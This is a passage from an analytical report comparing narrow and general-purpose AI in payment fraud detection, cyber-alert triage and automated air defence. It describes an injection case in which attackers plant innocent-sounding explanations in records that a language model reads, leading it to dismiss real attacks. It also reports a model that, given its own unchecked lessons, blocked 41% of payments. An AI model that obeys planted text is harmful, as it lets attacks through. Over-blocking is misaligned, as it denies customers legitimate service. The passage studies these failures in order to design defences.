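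Even in a bank, labels can be late or missing. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it, and Tan and colleagues allowed about two weeks for this in their experiment. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether it was fraudulent, which makes it hard to learn from false alarms.

General-purpose models can start work without labels. When Tan and colleagues gave the three language models only the current payment, the models scored 14 to 18 points below CatBoost on F1, a measure that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent. Adding the customer's recent payments narrowed the gap, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, finished 1.8 points ahead of CatBoost without having seen any labels. But periodic retraining raised CatBoost's score by 4.2 points, so the narrow system was still better if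 the company kept it up to date. Newer language models may do better than these three, which were no longer among the most advanced by late 2026.

A lack of labelled cases is a mixed advantage for general AI, because an organisation can start using a general model immediately but can't measure how often the model is wrong.

Drift gives general AI a better opening, because a narrow model becomes less accurate when opponents change their methods. Suppose they do so every *T* days, and the bank needs *L* days to retrain its system. The system catches 90% of attacks when it is up to date and 50% when it is stale. On average it catches

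0.9(1 − *L*/*T*) + 0.5(*L*/*T*).

If opponents change every 30 days, the narrow system catches an average of 77% when retraining takes 10 days and 86% when it takes 3. A general system that needs no retraining and always catches 80% does better only if retraining the narrow system takes more than seven and a half days. The bank might therefore gain as much from retraining faster as from switching to a different kind of AI.

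The formula assumes that retraining starts as soon as opponents change their method. If the bank has to wait two weeks for labels before a three-day retraining, *L* is 17 days and average detection falls to 67%. If *L* is longer than *T*, each new version is out of date before it arrives and detection stays at 50%.

The formula also assumes that attacks come at a steady rate, but criminals who find a method that works have good reason to use it heavily before the bank adapts. If half of all attacks fell within the ten stale days, the narrow system would catch 70% instead of 77%. Tan and colleagues' data includes such a burst, with 235 frauds in one week and between 38 and 103 in each of the other eight. *T* is not fixed either, since criminals may change methods sooner when the bank gets better at catching them. They can also learn to evade a general system, so its detection rate may not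 stay constant.

Of the 235 frauds in that week, 206 belonged to a coordinated attack that used many small payments. Retraining CatBoost raised its detection rate for this attack by 9 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6, with access to recent payments, had a detection rate 38 points higher than the original CatBoost. This is the best evidence here that general models cope better with new fraud methods. However, on a separate group of 55 high-value frauds that followed a new pattern, Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 16 points lower than the original CatBoost's, while the retrained CatBoost's was 4 points lower. A general model's overall detection rate can therefore hide large differences between types of attack.

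Tan and colleagues got better results by letting the system learn from its mistakes. Each week, a second language model analyzed confirmed errors and proposed new rules, and a conventional program accepted only those that past cases supported. The full system caught 42 percentage points more of the coordinated attack than the original CatBoost and 11 percentage points more of the high-value frauds. The checking step was important. In a comparison system without it, the models wrote their own lessons in ordinary language, and one, GPT-5.4, ended up blocking 41% of all payments, although only 5% were fraudulent.

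Detecting fraud in live traffic would be harder than in this test. The researchers kept all the confirmed frauds but only some of the legitimate payments, so fraud was about 60 times as common as in the bank's profile. With many more legitimate payments to check, even a low rate of false alarms could produce far more false alarms than there are real frauds.

### Variety of inputs and misleading text

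Narrow systems work best when every case arrives in the same form. A card payment has an amount, a time and a merchant, which fit in a table. But a suspicious insurance claim might include an email, photographs, a garage's invoice and a recorded phone call. A general-purpose model can read most of these directly, while engineers would have to convert each one into numbers for a narrow model. Language models can also use knowledge from their training. Tan and colleagues give the example of recognising a disposable email address as a possible warning sign without a rule for it.

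A narrow model can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. Canale tested a neural network that reads the raw contents of software files and flags those that may be malicious. The network flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar programming tools, but almost 30% of those built with tools absent from its training data. A second narrow model, which used gradient-boosted trees and measurements of each file's structure, performed well despite the same change. Designers can therefore make a narrow system more robust by choosing its input features well, as long as they anticipate the relevant changes.

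A language model's ability to read any text is also a weakness when attackers write some of it. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks. It dismissed even more when attackers could place innocent-sounding explanations in records they controlled, despite instructions to treat everything in those records as untrusted. Extra training didn't reliably help. In all six runs, reinforcement learning that rewarded a small model for correct verdicts made it dismiss more alerts about unfamiliar types of attack.

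A fraudster can't change the score from the bank's narrow system by offering an explanation, because the system reads only 87 measurements. Fraudsters can still evade it by making smaller payments or using a stolen phone, but these changes cost money or reduce the profit. Rivalry makes a system that can recognise new tricks more useful to the defender, but it also gives opponents a reason to mislead any system that takes their words into account. A general model is safer in a contested task if it reads only records that opponents can't edit, although this removes some of the variety of input that made it attractive.

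### Checking the output and the cost of errors

It is easier to trust a system with a task if people can quickly tell whether it has done the work properly. With a narrow system, they can usually count the errors. A payment eventually turns out to be fraudulent or legitimate, so a bank can calculate how often its fraud scorer is wrong. A ten-page summary of intelligence reports is much harder to assess. Relins and Birks point out that every sentence in such a summary might be true while the whole is misleading, because it omits something important or gives some evidence too much weight.

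They also doubt that human approval solves the problem. To find an error in a model's analysis, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently. Reviewers therefore can't check the model's work properly and still save time.

This dilemma applies to summaries but not to every task. Finding three linked payments among 10,000 may take a person a day, while confirming the link takes two minutes once a model has pointed to them. Canale required the language model to list the events behind each verdict, which makes this kind of check possible. Checking is much harder when the model finds nothing, because the reviewer would have to repeat the search. General-purpose AI therefore suits tasks where people can verify a positive finding quickly and tolerate some missed cases.

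The consequences of an error matter more for deciding how much authority to give a system than for choosing between a general and a narrow one. A bank that wrongly holds a payment can release it soon afterward, but money sent to a criminal may be gone for good. The bank can therefore let a system with an uncertain error rate place temporary holds on payments before letting it release them. Similarly, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a security analyst's time, while an attack that a model wrongly dismisses may continue for months.

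Narrow AI suits high-stakes, irreversible decisions mainly because its error rate is easier to measure. Small errors can also add up. The bank's scorer wrongly flags about 1,140 payments a day, and although each false alarm is minor, a system with ten times as many would be unacceptable.

The stakes of a task can be hard to know in advance. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. If an organisation allows general AI only in "low-stakes" work, the AI's output may still influence much more serious decisions later.

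### A preference for narrow tools

Relins and Birks conclude that police forces should prefer a narrow tool wherever it can solve the problem and they have the data, methods and expertise to build it, a principle they call technological parsimony. Studies of one face-matching system can help a force assess another, because both do the same job. Building a narrow system also requires developers to define the task, inspect the data and measure the errors, which is much of the work of making the system safe. A force that buys a general model can skip this work and still have something that appears to function.

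They admit that there will often be no viable narrow tool, because the training data may not exist, the task may be too new, or development may cost too much. In those cases they want the police force to record why it needs a general system, so that it doesn't choose one just for convenience. They also recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have developed and applied suitable tests for particular police tasks.

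The argument is most convincing for open-ended writing. It is weaker when a general model has to give a limited answer, such as the one-to-five risk score that Tan and colleagues requested from their language models. They measured the errors in these scores the same way as CatBoost's. Relins and Birks would still treat such a tool as general-purpose, however narrow the product built around it appears. This makes sense when the concern is misleading text or a provider's changes to the underlying model, but people can still measure the tool's accuracy.

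If organisations followed the rule, they would adopt narrow AI first for tasks with plenty of data and use general AI mostly for work that no narrow system could do. But general AI may arrive first even in tasks where a narrow system would be better, because it is more convenient. A police officer can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a specialist tool may take years to commission and test. Relins and Birks report that individual practitioners have driven the uptake of general-purpose AI in policing as much as official programmes have.

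### A narrow filter and a general investigator

Many of these trade-offs become easier if a narrow and a general system share a task. The narrow system checks every case and passes the suspicious or unclear ones to a general model, which can take longer and consider more evidence. Tan and colleagues describe this arrangement for payments, with gradient-boosted trees and fixed rules doing the initial screening. In one configuration of Canale's simulation, about 422,500 events a day produced 4,732 warning signals, which other software combined into 85 alerts for the language model. This division of work resembles the teams of specialists that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, except that a general model does the investigating.

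The filter and investigator together can catch fewer frauds than the filter alone. Suppose the 21,000 payments that the bank passes to the investigator include 95% of all frauds, and the investigator recognises 90% of those. The bank then catches 85.5% of frauds, slightly more than the 83% that its narrow scorer caught alone. If the investigator instead dismissed 31% of the frauds it saw, as the language model did with cyber attacks at the lower end of Canale's range, the bank would catch about 66%.

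Canale's solution is to decide in advance which alerts the model may close. The highest-risk alerts go straight to human analysts, and the model can dismiss others only if its reported confidence is at least 90%. The bank could similarly block every payment its narrow scorer flags and send the investigator only the less certain ones. If the investigator dismissed 31% of the frauds among these, the total caught would rise from 83% to about 91%. This estimate is optimistic, since uncertain cases are probably harder to judge, but the total can't fall below 83%. However, the investigator could no longer correct the scorer's 1,140 daily false alarms.

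With these limits and Google's Gemini 4 as the investigator, Canale's system found 61% of attacks and produced 5.8 false alarms a day. Four-fifths of the attacks it detected reached human analysts whatever the model concluded. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement, and a simulated attacker who adapted to it got none of seven attacks past it. In three new simulations, the system found 57% of attacks and the model dismissed four. There were too few attacks to show that the model is hard to fool. The simulation also made detection easier, because every computer kept complete logs and the software could readily connect records from different systems. The results are stronger evidence for limiting the model's authority than for trusting its judgement.

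The design does not remove the limits on time or human attention either. A bank still has to decide whether to hold or release a payment during an investigation that takes seconds or minutes. Holding it delays honest customers, while releasing it may let the money disappear. In Canale's simulation, making the computer network ten times as large halved the share of attacks found within a fixed daily limit on false alarms, because the attacks competed with many more unusual but harmless events for the analysts' attention.

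The most serious failure is with new attacks, the cases where an organisation might want general intelligence. Canale's system found only 17% of attacks of types its designers had not used to tune it. In related tests, tuning the detection rules to known attacks reduced the detection rate on new types by about two-thirds. A general investigator can't recognise a new method if a filter built around old ones has already discarded the evidence.

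The bank could also send the investigator a random sample of ordinary payments, but this is an expensive way to find rare events. At 50 cents each, 1,000 random payments a day would cost $3,500 a week and include about one fraud the narrow scorer had missed.

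## Fraud detection

A card payment can pass through five steps of a fraud defence. Software scores the payment for risk, and a separate program uses the score to approve or block it. Some payments also raise an alert, which an investigator looks into, and a confirmed case may be reported to the police or a regulator. AI came into use at these steps at very different times.

| Step | Who or what usually does it in 2026 | When AI arrived |
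|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Narrow models, often boosted trees; payment foundation models at some large firms | Neural networks in the early 1990s, boosted trees in the 2010s, payment foundation models from about 2025 |
| Blocking | Fixed rules that combine the score with limits chosen by staff | The rules are older than AI and still take the last step |
| Alert | The scorer and the rules, sometimes with an explanation in plain words | With the scorers |
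| Investigation | People, with help from language models in a minority of organisations | Language models after 2022 |
| Report | People, some of whom draft with a language model | Language models after 2022 |

Ant International, the company behind the Antom payment model, allows a quarter of a second to score a payment and, if necessary, block it. According to Han and colleagues, one program assembles the payment's details and looks up the recent history of the user, card and device, which typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The model then computes a risk score, in 47 milliseconds on average and within about 80 for 99% of payments. A "strategy platform" combines the score with the rules in force and makes the decision. Visa similarly separates scoring from the rules. In 2024 it introduced a score for the likelihood that somebody is guessing card details by trial and error. The score takes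 20 milliseconds to compute, and a bank can feed it into its own rules engine.

The software acts on these decisions without a person approving each one. Its authority is still limited, because the model only produces a score, and staff decide beforehand what that score can trigger.

### Rules, neural networks and boosted trees

Banks first automated fraud checks with handwritten rules, such as declining a third purchase within ten minutes in a country the cardholder had never visited. Such rules are easy for staff to explain, but criminals can work them out. In the early 1990s the American company HNC Software began selling Falcon, a neural network that learned from past cases to score card payments. In 1994 Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly described a network at Mellon Bank that found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as rule-based methods, with about one-twentieth as many false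 alarms. Both systems were narrow AI, trained on labelled cases for a single task, and they preceded general-purpose AI in payment scoring by roughly three decades.

Boosted trees became popular for fraud detection in the 2010s. They rely on measurements that engineers design, such as the number of purchases on a card in the past hour. According to Visa's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026), banks favour them because they are quick to deploy, easier to interpret than neural networks and accurate even when data are scarce. Some firms added neural networks that process a card's payments in order or use the links between accounts, devices and merchants.

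Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, faced a wave of card testing, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers to find the ones that still work. It used narrow AI models to reduce card testing by 80% over two years. Stripe cut the time it needed to launch an upgraded fraud model from a day or two to less than an hour, added dozens of limits on the number of requests its systems would accept, and built a model specifically for card testing. That model was difficult to build because card networks don't label card-testing transactions, so Stripe had to develop its own way of labelling them.

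### How a payment foundation model works

A payment foundation model learns how people normally pay before it is given a particular task. Its developers arrange each card's payments chronologically, so that the model trains on a history instead of isolated payments. They hide part of the history and train the model to recover it. Visa's TREASURE predicts sixteen features of the next payment, including the merchant, the country and the amount. PRAGMA, from the financial technology company Revolut, fills in masked details. Ant's model is given the start of a history and picks the matching summary of what happened next from a set of similar summaries.

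The records already contain the answers to these exercises, so developers need fraud labels only when they adapt the model to a task. TREASURE is a partial exception because it also learns from a flag for abnormal behaviour during its main training.

The method resembles the training of a language model, which predicts words, but payments cause some extra difficulties. Language models usually choose from fewer than a million pieces of text, while Visa's network has more than 150 million merchants. Comparing all of them at every step would take far too much memory, so Yeh and colleagues compare the real merchant with 1,024 others drawn at random. Let *h* be the model's summary of the card's history and *v* a list of numbers that represents the real merchant. Training then tries to minimise

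−log [ exp(*h*·*v*) / Σ exp(*h*·*v*ᵢ) ],

where the sum covers the real merchant and the random ones. The result is small when the history fits the real merchant much better than it fits the others. As the model improves, it gives similar numbers to merchants with similar customers. TREASURE ended up placing drug stores close to grocery shops, and merchants in Canada close to those in the United States, although nobody had told it to.

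The finished model turns each payment and its history into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, compared this to giving every payment a latitude and longitude. Engineers can feed the same embedding into small models for detecting fraud, assessing disputes or choosing how to authenticate a customer. Sands said that building a new model of this kind now took a weekend instead of three months.

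Much of the benefit comes from the history. A purchase in Boston becomes suspicious if the cardholder's phone was at home in California a few minutes earlier and the goods are unlike anything that person usually buys. An engineer could write a measurement to catch this pattern, but it is much harder to anticipate every useful combination of card, device, merchant and timing. The model learns these combinations without an engineer having to specify them.

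### Results at Stripe, Visa and Revolut

Stripe announced its foundation model in 2025 and used it first against card testing. Stripe's detection rate for these attacks on large businesses rose from 59% to 97%. The 64% improvement cited in its announcement is the relative increase between those two rates.

This is a big improvement in detecting one kind of attack, card testing, which suits the method because it produces a series of related payments. Stripe's announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Stripe's more detailed figures showed large gains for large users, but elsewhere the new model performed about as well as the older systems or slightly worse. The Stack also quotes Paolo Baldriga, an AI adviser, as warning that years of data on outdated frauds could skew a model's predictions.

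Stripe kept its specialised fraud models and gave them the new embeddings as an additional input, so those models still made the final prediction.

Visa's evidence comes from tests on past data. Yeh and colleagues trained TREASURE on payments by 30 million cardholders and reported a 111% improvement over the system Visa was using to detect abnormal behaviour, measured on an internal scale that Visa keeps secret. In November 2025 the team was still "actively working toward full production deployment", which includes a regulatory review and running a new model in parallel with the old one.

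In 2026 Visa began to promote a Large Transaction Model, without saying whether it is TREASURE under another name. Visa's paper on the model describes a proof of concept that caught more than five times as much fraud by value as a boosted-tree model in production, when both wrongly flagged five honest payments for each fraudulent one. Visa calls these results illustrative. In June Visa (2026) included the model in a list of new products, but gave no results from live payments. Like Stripe, Visa presents its model as an addition to a bank's existing fraud systems.

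Revolut's PRAGMA shows that a larger model doesn't help with every task. Its developers trained versions with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. For predicting whether a customer would pay for a subscription again the following month, *CADENCE* describes the improvement as modest and almost the same at every size. PRAGMA also has trouble detecting money laundering, according to Han and colleagues, because it reads each customer's history separately, while the evidence often lies in connections between customers.

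Other firms are moving in the same direction. Mastercard announced a foundation model in March 2026 and expects to use it in several product lines. TechInformed's *Mastercard builds a payments AI model* contrasts it with the narrower fraud tools the company launched in 2024. The Indian payments company Razorpay tried its own model on live transactions. Razorpay's *8x More International Card Fraud Stopped* (2026) reports an eightfold increase, but it is a paid press release, and the increase could be from a very low base.

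JPMorgan has built one model to detect fraud, predict whether a payment will be authorised and decide when to retry a failed one. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026) reports that, in the bank's comparisons, it beat the bank's task-specific models by up to 85.5% on card fraud, 27.4% on transfers through the American ACH network, and 22.8% on retries. The headline figure is the top of the range for card fraud, but the broader model performed better in all three comparisons.

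### The Antom trial

Ant International has published the most informative test, because it randomly assigned live payments to three competing models, about a third to each. Han and colleagues compared the models between 8 June and 14 October 2026. Two were already in production. XGB-Online used boosted trees that Ant periodically retrained, and the other was a SAINT-style neural network built to read tables. The new model, the Antom foundation model, has about 7 billion parameters and combines payment histories, tables of measurements and a map of connections between users.

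Every system could act on only 0.5% of payments. This makes the comparison much fairer, because a detector can always catch more fraud by blocking more customers. Here, a model could do better only by choosing its 0.5% more accurately. The cap also limits the model's authority, since it can't block a tenth of all payments, however suspicious they look.

For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without intervening. Once Ant knew which payments had gone wrong, it checked how many each model had ranked in its riskiest 0.5%. From 3 August, the models' scores determined real decisions, and Ant measured chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a customer disputes them.

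| System | Share of risky payments caught, before intervention | Change in chargeback rate, once live |
|---|---|---|
| XGB-Online (boosted trees) | 7.39% | baseline |
| SAINT-style neural network | 16.52% | −12.66% |
| Antom foundation model | 29.79% | −28.28% |

The foundation model caught four times as many risky payments as the boosted trees, but both models missed most of them. If Ant had blocked everything each model caught, the boosted trees would have let through 92.61% of the risky payments and the foundation model 70.21%, which is 24% fewer. This is consistent with the fall in chargebacks, which was 26.09% after Han and colleagues adjusted for differences in payment dates.

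The more widely quoted 37.88% reduction is in overall losses, after Ant recovered some money by contesting disputes, and covers a broader group of Ant's businesses. Losses were 24.07% lower than with the SAINT-style network.

Two features of the trial make the results less certain. Han and colleagues counted financial records received up to 25 October, only 11 days after the last payments, and many customers take longer than that to dispute a charge. This affects all three systems, but the gap between them could change if some types of fraud take longer to surface. Ant also designed the trial, built the winning model and chose the older models for comparison. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a companion paper, adds that the company monitored approvals and wrongly declined payments during its online experiments and could switch back to an earlier system.

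Even the best-performing model missed 70% of the risky payments. The representative bank used in the cost estimate above caught 83% of its frauds while flagging fewer than one payment in a thousand, so either that profile is optimistic or Ant's fraud is much harder to detect. Synthetic data can also give optimistic results. On IBM's synthetic card-payment data, the Antom model caught 83% of frauds within the 0.5% budget, compared with 72% for PRAGMA and 48% for TransactionGPT, although PRAGMA did slightly better than the Antom model with a 0.1% budget.

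The foundation model also needs fewer labels. Ant's Hong Kong business had only 732 labelled risk cases for training. A pretrained model that used a tenth of the labels caught about 28% of the risk cases within the budget, while the same design without pretraining caught about 10% using all of them. With so few cases, the results varied a lot between training runs. On two groups of merchants with more data, a pretrained model that used a quarter of the labels also beat one without pretraining that used all of them. A company entering a new market could therefore have a useful detector much sooner, which matters if fraud starts before the company has many labelled cases.

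### A broader kind of specialist

The improvement from these models could come mostly from better data and design rather than from their ability to do several jobs, so it does not necessarily confirm Sotala and Yampolskiy's expectation that fraud detection would use as much intelligence as it could get. Yeh and colleagues also trained a version of TREASURE only to detect abnormal behaviour, which makes it possible to roughly separate the two explanations.

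| Version | Detection of abnormal behaviour (production system = 1) |
|---|---|
| Trained for this task alone | 1.96 |
| Trained for many tasks, errors simply added up | 1.88 |
| Trained for many tasks, each with equal weight | 0.18 |
| Trained for many tasks, abnormal behaviour given priority | 2.12 |

The single-purpose version was already 96% better than the production system. Training for many tasks raised this to 111%, but only because the developers kept the other tasks from outweighing the abnormal-behaviour task. When every task had equal weight, the model was far worse than the system it was meant to replace. This is a clear case of the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warned about. Most of the gain came from reading long payment histories with a modern neural network, which a single-purpose model can also do.

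Ant's trial supports the same conclusion, though less directly. The SAINT-style network, which is narrow, achieved about two-fifths of the foundation model's gain in detection over the boosted trees. The rest of the gain came from several changes made at once, including pretraining, longer histories and the map of connections, so the trial can't isolate the effect of breadth.

Breadth within payments seems to help. When Han and colleagues had few labels for one group of merchants, pretraining on another group's longer histories worked better than pretraining on the first group's own. The model also routed payments better than Ant's existing system, raising the success rate by 2.16%. Knowledge from outside payments has had mixed results. Adding a text encoder pretrained on ordinary language made almost no difference to PRAGMA's predictions about subscriptions, but Yeh and colleagues mention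 later work in which a language model's descriptions of merchants and other categories improved TREASURE.

A payment foundation model is therefore best seen as a broader specialist. It can replace several narrow models within a bank, and its training method makes it general-purpose by Wang and colleagues' test, but it can't read a customer's email or write to the police. Yeh and colleagues also reject applying a language model directly to tables of payments, because language models handle amounts and other continuous numbers inefficiently and cost a lot to run.

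*The case for purpose-built generative AI in fraud prevention* (Zoldi, 2026) goes further and calls purpose-built models essential. Zoldi is chief analytics officer at FICO, which owns Falcon and sells fraud detection to banks, so FICO has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Visa, Stripe, Ant and the others have a similar interest in the success of their own models. Their agreement is still useful evidence about what they are building, because they could easily afford frontier models and are spending heavily on specialised ones. PYMNTS also found that 71% of financial institutions planned to build new fraud systems themselves, up from 44% a year earlier.

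### What fraud examiners use

Most organisations that deal with fraud lack the billions of records and teams of engineers that large payment companies have. In October 2025 the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) and the software company SAS sent a survey to 77,392 of the association's members for their *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026). They received 713 usable replies, a response rate of under 1%, and people interested in technology may have been more likely to answer. A quarter of the respondents work for governments, regulators or the police. Respondents' organisations most often use data analysis to look for fraudulent outgoing payments and purchasing fraud, so the survey covers much more than card payments.

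In these organisations, 25% used AI or machine learning to analyse data for fraud, up from 18% in the 2024 edition, and 16% used generative AI. Older methods remained more common. About half looked for exceptions and anomalies in their data, and 48% used automated warning signs or business rules.

Generative AI has spread much more slowly than fraud examiners expected. In the 2024 edition, 83% of organisations expected to adopt it within two years. By October 2025, most of the way through that period, 16% were using it and another 58% still planned to. The two surveys may have had different respondents, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way. The slow uptake fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adopt AI more slowly than the technology improves. Budget limits are one likely reason, since 83% of organisations called them a major or moderate obstacle to new anti-fraud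 technology.

The overall figures suggest that narrow AI came first and is still ahead, but the software in use makes this less certain. ACFE and SAS asked what software organisations used for each of eleven techniques. Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT are among the programs named most often for two of them, apparently machine learning and generative AI. If machine learning is one of the two, some organisations counted as using it may be using a general-purpose assistant, in which case the 25% overstates how many have a trained fraud model.

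A small company with no data scientists might adopt general-purpose AI first because nobody would have built it a narrow system. Its fraud examiner might never have had a machine-learning tool and now pastes a list of suppliers into Copilot to look for suspicious duplicates. This is a plausible exception to the order seen in banks, and it requires only a lack of resources, not rivalry or speed. The survey's totals can't show how many organisations followed this path, and some respondents may have used "machine learning" loosely.

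Rivalry seems to influence where organisations use generative AI. Its users most often apply it to detecting phishing and scams (49%), followed closely by identifying risks and writing reports. More than half of all respondents had seen an increase in each type of AI-assisted fraud in the survey, and 44% reported a significant rise in deepfake social engineering, in which a criminal imitates a real person's face or voice. Only 7% thought their organisation was more than moderately prepared. These attacks use language, images or speech, which a model built for tables of payments can't process.

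### Alerts, investigations and reports

Better scoring can reduce the need for investigation. PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026) describes a gift-card exchange that bought custom fraud models from Sardine. The share of orders needing manual review fell from as much as 18% to 0.25%, and the chargeback rate fell from 0.53% to 0.29%. This is one satisfied customer's experience, but it shows that narrow AI competes with general AI even in investigation, by leaving fewer cases to investigate.

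The remaining cases involve reading messages, comparing accounts and writing down what happened. This work suits language models better, but automating it is not yet common. In the ACFE and SAS survey, 29% of organisations automated any routine investigation tasks, by any method, and 8% used AI agents. Of those using generative AI, 45% wrote reports with it, or about 7% of all organisations surveyed. One respondent had used AI to draft parts of a report, find relevant regulations and help trace transactions. In this kind of work, the system's output is advisory and a person remains responsible for the document.

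The best measurements of a language-model agent on payment cases come from Tan and colleagues' tests at Coinbase. All 16,140 payments had already passed the company's earlier screening, which had therefore missed the 813 frauds among them. This makes the agent's 42-point lead over an unretrained boosted-tree model in one coordinated attack more impressive. A bank would also be most likely to use such an agent to check payments that had passed a first screening. However, Tan and colleagues replayed past payments and kept the company's rules for sending cases to the agent secret, so the results don't show how it would perform in production.

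An agent that helps an investigator also needs a different kind of test. Besides whether it catches more fraud, a bank would want to know how long each case takes, how often the investigator reverses the agent's conclusion, and how many frauds the agent mistakenly dismisses. Mistaken dismissals deserve the most attention, given how many real attacks the language model dismissed in Canale's simulation.

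General-purpose AI also contributes to scoring indirectly, by helping people build the narrow systems. Stripe uses language models as judges to supply missing labels for its payment data. Organisations in the ACFE and SAS survey most often expect to use generative AI for writing rules for data analysis or machine learning (55%), writing or checking code (51%) and training models (49%). Tan and colleagues' system already used a language model to write new rules. A general model that is too slow to judge a payment in 200 milliseconds can still improve the narrow system offline. If this becomes common, better general AI could strengthen narrow fraud detectors and delay their replacement.

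### Explanations and regulation

Banks may have to explain a blocked payment to a customer, and must convince their supervisors that a model works. In the ACFE and SAS survey, 82% of organisations called explainability or auditability important when deciding whether to adopt generative AI. But only 6% of respondents were completely confident that they could explain how their AI models made anti-fraud decisions, and 16% were not confident at all. The confidence question covered all kinds of machine learning, so the problem didn't start with language models. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, partly because they had bought it from someone else.

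Payment foundation models make fraud scores harder to explain. An engineer can see that a boosted-tree model relied on the number of purchases in the past hour, but the numbers in an embedding don't correspond to named features. Companies have begun to generate explanations separately. Each alert from Visa's A2A Protect, which screens transfers between bank accounts, includes a plain-language reason for the warning. Stripe has a slower version of its foundation model that writes explanations, though Sands said it couldn't yet do so in real time. A readable explanation helps an investigator decide where to look, but it may not describe what caused the high score. A bank would have to test that, for example by changing the feature mentioned and checking whether the score falls.

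In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance in 2011 that set the pattern for supervising models. They told banks to check that a model's design is sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with later outcomes. They also said that people independent of the developers should challenge the model, and that the same principles apply to models a bank buys. Ant's eight weeks of scoring without intervention are the kind of evidence supervisors want. A bank would find it much harder to produce such evidence for a language model's case summaries.

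The European Union's AI Act treats fraud detection more leniently than some other uses of AI in finance. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight, but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. This distinction is awkward when one model does both jobs, as PRAGMA can, because the same core could support one product that the law treats as high-risk and another that it doesn't. The Act also has separate duties for general-purpose models. In 2025 guidelines, the European Commission indicated that these duties apply to models that can generate language, images or video and exceed a threshold of computing power. A model that only produces numbers about payments doesn't fit that description.

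European law therefore gives banks little reason to keep language models out of payment scoring in particular. Speed, cost and accuracy explain their absence better. Regulation probably has more effect on how quickly a bank can replace one scorer with another, because even a clearly better model has to run alongside the old one for weeks or months before the bank can rely on it.

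## Weapons, air defence and image recognition

Navies let computers fire guns about a decade before banks let neural networks score card payments. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. Its radar finds an approaching object, and its computer checks whether the object's speed and course could make it hit the ship. If so, the gun fires and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so a sailor has time to stop the gun but not to aim it. In 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, named Phalanx and the Aegis destroyers as systems in which the American military had used autonomy "for decades" (DefenseScoop, 2023).

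### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

The American Patriot system, which dates from the 1980s, defends an area on land against aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects objects and repeatedly measures their positions, which gives their speed, height and course. A computer compares these with stored descriptions of aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (weapons that home in on radars). The battery also sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer with a code. The computer then ranks the threats, largely by how soon each could hit something the battery defends, and calculates when to launch an interceptor.

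In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a launch and an operator has to approve it. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator intervenes, so switching from semi-automatic to automatic moves the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise machines, has put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds. Similarly, a ballistic missile falling at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 20 kilometres in 13 seconds. If several missiles arrive together, an operator who has to approve each launch may run out of time for the last ones.

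Engineers wrote in advance the rules Patriot used to tell a missile from an aircraft, and the computer applied them in a fixed order. This is what Sotala and Yampolskiy meant by calling missile defences automatic. Some people would not call such a system AI. If it is AI, it is as narrow as a chess program, but it still had authority to launch a missile.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report, the Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not respond to the battery's query. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from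 the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second aircraft, an American Navy Hornet, was shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). Operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but there was no missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

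In 2003, Patriot did well at the job it was designed for, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. But its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, and it instead faced those nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

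The coalition had about 60 Patriot units. If every flight had passed every unit, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, and two mistakes would be an error rate below one in a million. The real number of encounters was certainly smaller, but even with a hundredth as many, the rate would be under one in 10,000. The representative bank's fraud scorer wrongly flags about 270 payments in every million, which is tolerable because the bank can release them. A narrow system with a very low error rate can still be unacceptable if it encounters far more harmless objects than its designers expected and its mistakes can't be undone.

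The British inquiry thought Patriot's stored description of an anti-radiation missile should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had. The description was very broad because it covered weapons from all over the world. A more general system that knew the Iraqi air force was barely flying might have doubted that the Tornado was a threat, but in the same van it would still have lacked a communications link.

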